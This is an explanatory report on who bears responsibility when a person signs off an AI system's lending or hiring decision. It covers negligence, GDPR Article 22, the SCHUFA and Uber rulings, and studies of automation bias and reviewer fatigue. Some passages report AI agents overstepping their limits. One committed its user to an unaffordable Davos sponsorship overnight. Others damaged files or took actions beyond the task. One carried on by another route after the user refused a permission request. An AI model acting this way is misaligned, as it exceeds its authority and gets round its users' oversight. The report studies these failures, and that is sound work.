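# Responsibility and liability when an AI system makes a business decision and a person signs it off

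## What happens when an AI system supplies the decision and a person signs it off?

Banks, insurers, employers and other firms increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to work out whom to lend to, whom to hire, what premium to charge and which invoices to pay. The software learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. At many firms, an employee, the approver, looks at the system's output and confirms it before the firm pays the money or sends the rejection letter.

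Someone who loses by a wrong decision can turn to several parties. The approver signed off the decision that the system produced. The deploying firm ("deployer" in many statutes) uses the system in its own business and set up the process. The supplier ("developer" in many statutes) built or sold the system and probably doesn't know who the customer is. Directors and insurers are less directly involved.

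Managers have always signed things that subordinates prepared, and much of the law on that carries over to AI. But a manager can ask a junior why a figure looks odd, and it is harder to question an AI system in this way. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has studied liability for harm from AI. *Can AI be sued*, a commentary on the taskforce's draft by the law firm Bristows, lists the traits the taskforce had in mind when it called AI autonomous: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user.

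### Three ways to divide the work

An AI system can inform a person who decides, as when a loan officer reads the whole file, including the system's credit score, and reaches a view. The system can also decide subject to a person's approval, so that the officer starts from the system's "decline" and has to find a reason to override it. Or the system can act alone, with people reviewing the results later, if at all.

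People in the industry use "human in the loop" both when a person decides with advice from an AI and when a person approves the AI's decision, which causes confusion. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, use the phrase only for systems in which the AI drives the decision and a person supervises or validates it. They use "AI in the loop" when the person remains the main decision-maker. A person who takes advice may misread it or rely on it too heavily. A person who approves decisions is there to stop the system's errors, and any error they miss takes effect. People can easily move from the first role to the second without noticing. For example, an officer who stops reading the file and looks only at the score has moved from taking advice to giving approval, even though the job description is the same.

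*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on how the law of civil wrongs should treat AI that carries out tasks, describes real cases of what can go wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. In another case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, with nobody awake to check its work, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not afford that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

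Financial firms seem to prefer keeping a person involved when they use AI agents. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, surveyed firms about their use of agents in 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents approve outcomes for customers.

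Those figures concern agents, the newest kind of system, but lenders used statistical models long before agents existed. In the worldwide survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of financial firms had AI for modelling credit risk at the pilot stage or beyond. A pilot may never affect a real customer, and neither survey counted how many decisions a person had signed off, so the scale of the practice is hard to estimate.

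### The lender and the 400 loans

Suppose a lender buys a system from a supplier to recommend whether to approve or decline each personal loan application. A credit officer must confirm every recommendation before it takes effect, and has to get through 400 in an eight-hour day. That leaves an average of 72 seconds per application if the officer takes no breaks.

In one case, the system recommends declining an applicant with a steady income and a clean repayment record. The officer confirms the recommendation, and the applicant borrows elsewhere at a higher rate. In another, the system recommends approving several loans to people who will not repay them. The officer confirms those too, and the lender loses the money.

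The most obvious reason for a lender to set things up like this is cost. An officer who assessed every application from scratch would get through only a small fraction of 400 in a day. But without the officer, the lender would have nobody to notice that the system had read a salary of 52,000 as 5,200. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, describes the choice as a trade-off between the speed of automation and the safety of human intervention, and adds that having a person present does not by itself fix every problem in a badly designed system.

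The law also gives firms a reason to have a person sign off. European data protection law restricts some decisions that software makes alone. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) describes a €492,000 fine on a financial firm whose algorithms had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, without human oversight. The breach was in how the firm dealt with applicants who then asked for an explanation, so a quick signature on each rejection would not have prevented the fine. Still, the case could understandably make a compliance department want a person in the process. Some firms may also want a signature so that they have a named person to blame.

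A firm may also want sign-offs as evidence of what it can automate later. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people keep approving the same kind of action, the firm may be able to automate it safely, while frequent overrides point to a need for tighter limits or a better model. This works only if the approvals reflect the quality of the system's decisions. An officer with 72 seconds per file may approve nearly everything because the system is good or because there is no time to do anything else, and the approval rate looks the same either way. An approval given without the time, information or authority to reach a different result is a token sign-off, also known as rubber-stamping. Even a year of token sign-offs gives a lender very little evidence about whether its system works.

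Cheng and Cheng would not design the lender's process this way. They want firms to call on a person only when a lot of money is at stake, the model's confidence is low, the case is unlike those the model has handled before, or the law requires it. If the lender sent its officer only one recommendation in ten, the officer would have twelve minutes for each of those 40 files. The other 360 would go through with no human check, so the lender would be relying on the system to flag its own doubtful decisions. Which design is safer depends on how well the system can flag its mistakes and how many mistakes a person can catch at 72 seconds per file, given that people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong (automation bias).

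### Who loses, and who might pay

The credit officer is the approver and the lender is the deploying firm. The lender's directors agreed to buy the system, or at least let others buy it, and they answer to shareholders and regulators for how the business runs. The supplier is important too, since DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the British survey and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material to their business. An insurer may have insured any of these parties. The applicant is the person affected, and chose neither the system nor the process.

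Losses come in three kinds. Harm to outsiders falls first on someone like the applicant, who has to find a party to claim from. The firm's own loss, as with the bad loans, falls on the lender. No outsider has reason to complain, and the lender can only try to pass the loss on to its supplier, its insurer or conceivably its own staff. A regulatory penalty is money an authority takes from a party for breaking a rule, as in Hamburg. It compensates nobody, and the authority can impose it even where no customer can prove a loss.

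### The legal vocabulary

English law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so nobody can sue it or collect a debt from it. Responsibility has to rest with people and companies. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in its final statement of July 2026, concluded that English law can largely deal with harm caused by AI without a special regime. The statement does not bind the courts. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* points out that few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so lawyers still have to work out much of the law here from older cases.

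Liability can come from a contract or from duties that the law imposes regardless of agreement. Between businesses, the contract often settles who bears a loss. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that where there is no contract, the question often falls to the law of negligence. The lender has a contract with its supplier, but the applicant has none with the supplier and never reached a loan agreement with the lender.

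*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm. If the lender owed the applicant a duty, the applicant would also have to show that a reasonable lender would have allowed more than 72 seconds for the review, and that a longer review would have changed the result. If a careful officer with the same file would also have declined the application, the short review did not cause the harm.

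Another difficulty for the applicant is that a more expensive loan is a *pure economic loss*, a financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts in England and the United States are reluctant to award damages for such losses in negligence, partly because one mistake can cost many strangers money. They usually look for a special relationship, such as that between an adviser and a client who relied on the advice. Lenders also have no general duty to lend to the public. The applicant may have a stronger claim under a statute, such as one that bans discrimination in credit.

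*Vicarious liability* makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. It applies only if a human employee has committed a wrong. If the credit officer was careless, the lender is liable for that carelessness. But if the officer did everything anyone could do in 72 seconds, there may be no wrong for which the lender is vicariously liable. The applicant would then have to show that the lender itself was careless, perhaps in setting the quota.

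In the law of *agency*, an agent is someone authorised to act for another party, the principal, who is bound by what the agent agrees to within that authority. When the officer confirms a bad loan, the lender has made a contract and ordinarily cannot back out on the ground that its software was wrong. An "AI agent" is not an agent in this sense because it is not a person, although Yao borrows from the law on agents and employees to ask whether a system has departed from the task its user gave it.

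*Strict liability* applies whether or not the defendant was careless. *Product liability*, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for defective products, is strict to varying degrees in many countries. It developed around defects like faulty brakes and mostly covers injury and property damage, so it is poorly suited to a wrongly refused loan.

Often more than one party is at fault. Suppose the applicant paid an extra $2,000 in interest, and a court holds the lender 70% to blame and the supplier 30%. *Comparative fault* divides damages according to those shares, so the lender owes $1,400 and the supplier $600. If the supplier goes bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the applicant gets $1,400 and is $600 short. Under *joint and several liability*, the applicant may collect the whole $2,000 from either party. The lender then pays all of it and has a claim for contribution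 against the supplier, which has no money to pay it.

An *indemnity* is a promise by one party to repay another for losses or claims. The lender may have obtained one from the supplier when it bought the system, or may have given one if the supplier had more bargaining power. The applicant can still sue the same parties, but the indemnity affects whether the lender or the supplier ultimately bears the loss.

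Yao notes that under a California law known as AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot plead the system's autonomous operation as a defence on its own. The law leaves open how those parties should divide the loss.

### Blame, liability and the bill

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which most people think depends on what a person knew and could control. Legal liability concerns whom a court or regulator can hold to account, and the duty to pay concerns who ultimately covers the loss. In everyday speech, a question like "who is accountable?" can mean any of the three.

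That may partly explain why surveys on this question show such divided opinions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked regulators, financial firms and AI vendors who should be accountable. The regulators' most common answer, at 38%, was that the regulated financial institution should bear primary responsibility, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. About a quarter of vendors and 22% of firms favoured sharing accountability, compared with 9% of regulators.

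In the case of the applicant whom the lender wrongly turned down, the person most to blame may be the operations manager, who set the quota of 400 knowing that nobody could check files at that speed. If the applicant has a good claim under a statute, the lender is probably the party legally liable. If the lender's insurance covers the claim, the insurer pays, apart from any excess. The credit officer, whose name is on the rejection, may owe nothing but still lose their job.

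The outcome is different for the bad loans. Suppose the supplier knew it had never tested the system on borrowers like these and didn't say so. Most people would blame the supplier, but if the contract validly caps its liability at one year's fees, the lender can recover no more than that under the contract, however large the loss. Unless an insurer covers the rest, the lender's shareholders bear it, though they had less to do with the decision than anyone else involved.

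## Can a person who signs off catch the system's mistakes?

A person who signs off can sometimes catch the system's mistakes, but people who approve a long run of machine decisions tend to miss most of the bad ones. In one test with more than a thousand people, only about one in seven stopped a dangerous action hidden among routine requests. Loan officers have done better where they spoke to each applicant for half an hour and learned information the system didn't have.

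### What researchers knew before 2025

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the "ironies of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes the central irony, the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills fade, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Later studies are mostly consistent with this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated advice they would not have chosen themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. In 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when researchers showed them an AI's wrong answer. But judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits, so people don't always become more compliant over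 time.

In the best-known experiment on hiring, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a job that needed strong mathematics. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the recruiters' judgments could be checked. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others used a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew how accurate theirs was.

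Recruiters followed the 75%-accurate system in 53% of cases and the 85%-accurate system in 74%. They spent about 20 seconds on an application without AI or with the 85% system, and about 30 seconds with the 75% system. Those with the 75% system scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that combined accuracy with confidence. This difference was only borderline significant, and a plain count of right and wrong answers showed no clear difference, so the result doesn't prove that worse AI leads to better decisions, as is often claimed. More worryingly, recruiters with the 85% system got only about 74% of their decisions right, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

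Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do the checking these policies ask of them. Green concluded that the policies give false comfort and help government agencies justify using faulty algorithms.

### How often people click "approve"

Many AI coding agents ask the programmer for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that these requests lead to approval fatigue, where "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

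Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most of the commands are probably safe, but people also seem much more willing to object to a plan they can follow than to one more command after dozens of others.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

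Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that checker the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, so someone guarding their own files might well take more care.

Evidence from real use suggests that many people who sign off don't catch the system's mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Writing rules in advance may not help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants set their own rules for when an agent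 had to ask for approval. In that group, the agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

### Recruiters and bankers

These results may not apply to business decisions, because a loan application is easier to read than code. Two large experiments tested hiring and lending directly.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, they chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the recommendations leaned towards one group, participants favoured that group up to 90% of the time. The recommendations sometimes influenced even participants who thought they were poor quality.

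The candidates were closely matched in quality, so following the AI rarely meant picking someone visibly worse. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people accept an obvious error, but it is a good guide to how often they go along with discrimination. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can find every recommendation reasonable and never notice that the system turns down one group more often than another.

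*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" one that used both. The participants knew which kind they had.

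The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. The discriminatory system still tilted their choices against women, whereas people working alone had slightly favoured women. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

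### Why approvers miss errors

Suppose the credit officer opens a file and the first thing on the screen is "decline". People are more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring. If the officer then finds evidence in the applicant's favour, such as a clean repayment record, automation bias makes it easy to assume that the system has already taken it into account.

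The officer then repeats this check 400 times. Tired people tend to fall back on rules of thumb, such as trusting a well-written recommendation. A good system makes this worse, because errors are rare and checking usually turns up nothing.

Dell'Acqua has a simple model of this. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and a careful check always gives the right answer but takes effort that reduces this value by *C*. Checking is then worth 1 − *C*, and accepting the recommendation is worth the probability that it is right. If *C* is 0.2, checking is worth 0.8, so the reviewer will check a system that is 75% likely to be right, and the final decision will be correct. If the system is 85% likely to be right, the reviewer will accept its recommendation and be wrong 15% of the time. The more accurate system leads to worse decisions even though the reviewer acts rationally in both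 cases. Real checks don't always find the right answer, so the effect should be weaker in practice, but the incentive is the same.

Experience can correct this if people find out about the mistakes. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users became less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made errors. A credit officer gets much less feedback, because bad loans take months to go wrong, and applicants who are wrongly turned down go elsewhere and never appear in the figures.

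Disagreeing with the system also means more work and more personal risk for the officer than agreeing. Accepting takes one click, while an override means more reading, probably a written reason, and fewer files finished that day. If the override turns out to be wrong, the mistake is plainly the officer's own. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. It is also hard to keep refusing when refusals have little effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes a user who refused several permission requests, only for the agent to carry on by another route.

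The deploying firm controls much of what determines whether a reviewer catches the system's mistakes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) attributes automation bias to motivation and the organisation of work as well as to the design of the system. A lender, for example, sets its reviewers' quota, even though the supplier designs the screen they use.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an AI agent makes people worse at supervising it. A supervisor needs attention, a grasp of what the agent is doing, and enough skill to recognise a mistake. People keep these by doing the work themselves. Once the agent does the work, the supervisor practises less and follows the details less closely, and someone new to the field may never acquire the skill.

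They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has performed well. A tired reviewer approves output that is fluent and easy to skim, and if those approvals go back into training, the system gets better at producing output that tired reviewers approve. If the lender's supplier retrained its model on the credit officer's sign-offs, it would count every error the officer missed as a correct answer.

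Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while many other steps are under way. They agree that better explanations can help, but say these won't solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations in detail and a plausible one can increase trust in a wrong answer.

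This position paper draws on other people's research, and its evidence that AI agents cause lasting damage is still thin. That evidence is mostly developers' own accounts and early work, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The evidence for decline within a single session is stronger, because Anthropic reported a fall from 17% to 5%. But that decline isn't universal, since Dell’Acqua's recruiters were as accurate in the second half of their 32 scored applications as in the first.

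Loss of skill may be easier to see in a firm than in a person. A Chinese small-business lender relied on loan officers until 2020, then let AI make every decision, and brought human judgement back in 2023. It filled the new role with experienced officers from other financial institutions. If those institutions had automated too, the lender might have had trouble finding them.

### Loan officers who improved on the system

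The best evidence that reviewers can add value also comes from that lender. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of the lender's officers approved in 2024. The AI system analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision.

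The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 if the lender had followed the AI. But in around 43% of the loans, the officer's changes reduced the profit. The comparison also depends on the assumption that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms. Much of the gain came from lending larger sums, so the study may partly show that the system was too cautious.

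The officers did best when they used information that the system lacked, such as whether a borrower's children would help repay the loan. They did worse when tired or under pressure. As a share of the amount lent, the average gain was only about 0.21%. Approving a loan in the busiest hours rather than at other times cost about 0.23%. The firm displayed each officer's number of approvals on a large screen, and officers who were behind their colleagues lost about 0.7%.

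Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on loan applications in which people and an algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and the gains came from a small number of well-chosen overrides. Evaluators did well when contradictions among the algorithm's stated reasons led them to override it, but too much disagreement made decisions worse. The collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without a significant rise in risky approvals.

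*My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a study at a European savings bank, likewise did not support the common worry that bankers inefficiently override AI advice. Machines can still be better lenders than people. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than the human process, with 6.8% lower default rates. A reviewer has to bring something extra, and most of these successful reviewers had either new information or a reliable sign of where to look.

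### What makes checking better

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's, which prevents anchoring. Firms can plant known errors and see who catches them, rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, enforce breaks, and drop targets that reward speed. The ideas are sensible, but the paper reports no measured gains from them. Some also have drawbacks. For example, tracking how long each person spends on a file is workplace surveillance, and staff who know about it can leave the file open for longer.

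Where researchers have measured a change, the gains are mostly modest:

- **Bias training.** Participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype.
- **Showing the system's reasons.** In the loan experiment, this barely changed how often evaluators disagreed, but it made their overrides more accurate. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found clear improvement at an Asian microloan company when evaluators had both machine explanations and a large amount of information about the borrower.
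- **Changing the bonus.** In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to weigh the quality of loans equally with their number. Officers then got more value from what they learned about borrowers, but fatigue and unwarranted distrust of the AI did more harm than before.
- **Fewer cases.** Anthropic's testers caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as they did after 50 prompts. Even so, fresh reviewers missed five out of six.

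The automated checker produced the largest difference in any of these studies, 89% against 13.6%. That suggests using software to check for the errors it can find. A rule that compares the salary on a payslip with the salary in the system would catch a misread 52,000 every time, without anyone having to stay alert for it.

### The officer with 72 seconds

The credit officer has more time per file than Dell'Acqua's recruiters used, so the 400 files a day may be a bigger problem than the 72 seconds spent on each. Suppose the system is wrong on 2% of them, or eight a day, spread evenly. If loan officers tired in the same way as Anthropic's testers, the officer would catch 17% of the errors in the first 50 files, which take an hour, and 5% after that, or about one error every two days. Reviewing loan files differs from reviewing computer commands, so the true figure could be much higher. But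 if the officer wrongly overturned just 1% of the 392 sound recommendations, that would add about four errors a day.

Whether the officer can catch an error also depends on the kind of error. In 72 seconds the officer could spot a file that contradicts itself, especially if the screen highlighted the contradiction. The officer wouldn't have time to phone the applicant, and couldn't tell from individual files that the system was treating one group unfairly. The average officer in the Chinese study approved 792 loans in a year, while this officer reviews that many files in two days.

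On these assumptions, the lender would lose less than half a caught error a day by switching to Cheng and Cheng's design and sending the officer only 40 doubtful files a day. If half of the eight errors were among those 40, and the officer caught half of them with the extra time, the lender would catch two a day. The lender could measure these numbers instead of guessing. Over a month, it could slip a few dozen files with known errors into the queue, stop them before they reached any customer, and count how many the officer sent back.

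## When does the law count a sign-off as a human decision?

A sign-off usually counts as a human decision only if the person understood the system's output, looked at the evidence behind it and had the power to reach a different result. A signature alone isn't enough for European courts or for regulators in Britain and California. The rules differ more in how a real review affects a firm's duties. In some places it removes the special duties for automated decisions, but in Colorado it hardly changes them.

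The main European cases concern Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

There are three exceptions. A firm may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

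The word "solely" therefore matters a lot, because none of this applies to the lender if the credit officer's click makes the refusal a human decision.

### The credit score that was itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong.

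According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it can.

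The Court considered each condition of Article 22 in turn. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. On the effect on the applicant, the German court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role" in whether someone got credit, so producing it was a decision under Article 22.

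The Court also wanted to close a gap that would leave applicants with no explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

This matters for sign-offs because the Court looked at what happened to applicants with low scores and gave little weight to who had formally refused them. But the Court didn't rule on rubber-stamping, and it didn't discuss whether an employee at the bank had reviewed OQ's application, or how carefully.

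The "draws strongly" test is also a poor measure of how carefully people review. Suppose a system is very accurate and a loan officer spends half an hour on every file. The officer will still agree with nearly every recommendation to decline, so a low score will lead to refusal in almost all cases. On a literal reading of the test, the score would be the decision even though the officer reviewed every file carefully. Verfassungsblog also points out that the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it but not when another does. This is a problem for SCHUFA, which has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a bank will use the score.

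For the lender with the 400 loans, much depends on who runs the system. A supplier that calculates scores and sends them to the lender, as SCHUFA did, may have duties under Article 22. If the supplier only sells software that the lender runs on its own data, any automated decision is probably the lender's. A court would then have to examine what the credit officer actually does.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

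The Amsterdam courts had to answer that kind of question about Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, costing them much of their income. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. In 2021 the first court accepted this as human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports that nobody at Uber had been in personal contact with the drivers or heard their side. The court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". It also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team talked to a driver after a first warning before deciding whether to close the account.

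The appeal court therefore treated the closures as solely automated, which gave the drivers a right to an explanation. It also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets entitled it to withhold details of how its fraud detection worked, according to Jacob Turner of the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, who had advised the drivers' lawyer on parts of the case.

Uber lost largely because it couldn't prove what its reviewers had done. A firm with diligent reviewers could lose the same way if it kept no records. To be safe, a firm would need to record what its reviewers opened, how long they spent and how often they overruled the system.

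A much bigger Uber case followed in 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for making decisions with no human involvement, rather than for token sign-offs. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October 2026 that Uber had appealed and that there was no final court decision yet. Even so, a fine of that size gives other firms a strong reason to put a person somewhere in the process.

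### Four written tests

The GDPR doesn't define how much human involvement is enough. Newer rules try to.

The California Privacy Protection Agency has written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person is involved in the way the rules describe. Critics of the draft asked the agency to add that reviewers need enough time and resources. In *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of replies to public comments, the agency answered that a reviewer must analyse the system's output and that this already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". That helps anyone who wants to challenge a quota of 400 files a day, but they would be relying on the agency's interpretation because the rule doesn't contain those words.

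Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* dates the change to 5 February 2026 and describes it as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the British data protection regulator, explained what "meaningful" involves. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May, and the Information Commission replaced the ICO in September. In mid-November the new body's report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

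Under the British draft, a firm can't rely on occasional spot checks, because nobody looks at the decisions in between. The person has to step in before the firm applies the decision, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement. But the draft sets no minimum time for the review. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats that as a human decision without saying how long the review should take.

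The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending, hiring, housing and several other fields. It defines meaningful human review in detail and, unusually, requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output".

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them properly. The systems the Act classes as high-risk include those that assess whether people are creditworthy. A separate article requires firms that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them.

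| Rule | What the person needs | When it matters | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | Knows how to interpret and use the output; analyses it along with other relevant information; has authority to change the decision | The duties on automated decisions apply only if human involvement falls short | 1 January 2027 for firms already using such systems |
| UK data protection law, with the ICO's draft criteria | Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect it; can influence the outcome; has authority to alter it; has suitable training; takes the relevant data into account | The safeguards for automated decisions apply only if human involvement falls short | Law since 5 February 2026; guidance not final in mid-November 2026 |
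| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Has authority to approve, change or override; considers the primary evidence; has training; doesn't default to the output; has enough information to understand it | The duties apply whenever the output materially influences the decision, and a person who loses out can ask for this review | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system | Suppliers must always make this possible in high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for credit systems, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

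### What a firm gains by adding a person

In California, a firm that uses AI to make decisions without human involvement has to assess the risks, notify people beforehand, let them opt out and give them access to information about the decision. A firm with a real reviewer has none of these duties. This gives firms a good reason to hire a real reviewer, but an even stronger incentive to hire a cheaper one who only appears to review the decisions. That reviewer gets through many more files, and a regulator can't easily tell the difference from outside.

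Several people who commented on California's rules made this objection. An earlier draft had covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The agency changed this to "substantially replaces", which excluded many systems that involve a person. Some commenters said that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The California agency replied that a business can't simply certify itself out of the rules, because they apply according to how it actually uses the technology. That is correct as law, but someone still has to find out how the business uses it. The people who lose out from a decision may never learn that software was involved, because a firm that claims human involvement doesn't have to notify them.

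Firms also seem to get this wrong unintentionally. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the ICO thinks many employers that automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that firms apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* adds that many organisations don't realise their hiring tools come with specific legal duties.

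The British reform probably gives firms less reason to fake a human review. Before it, the law banned most automated decisions, and a firm that admitted to making them needed one of a few narrow exceptions. Now a firm can usually go ahead if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

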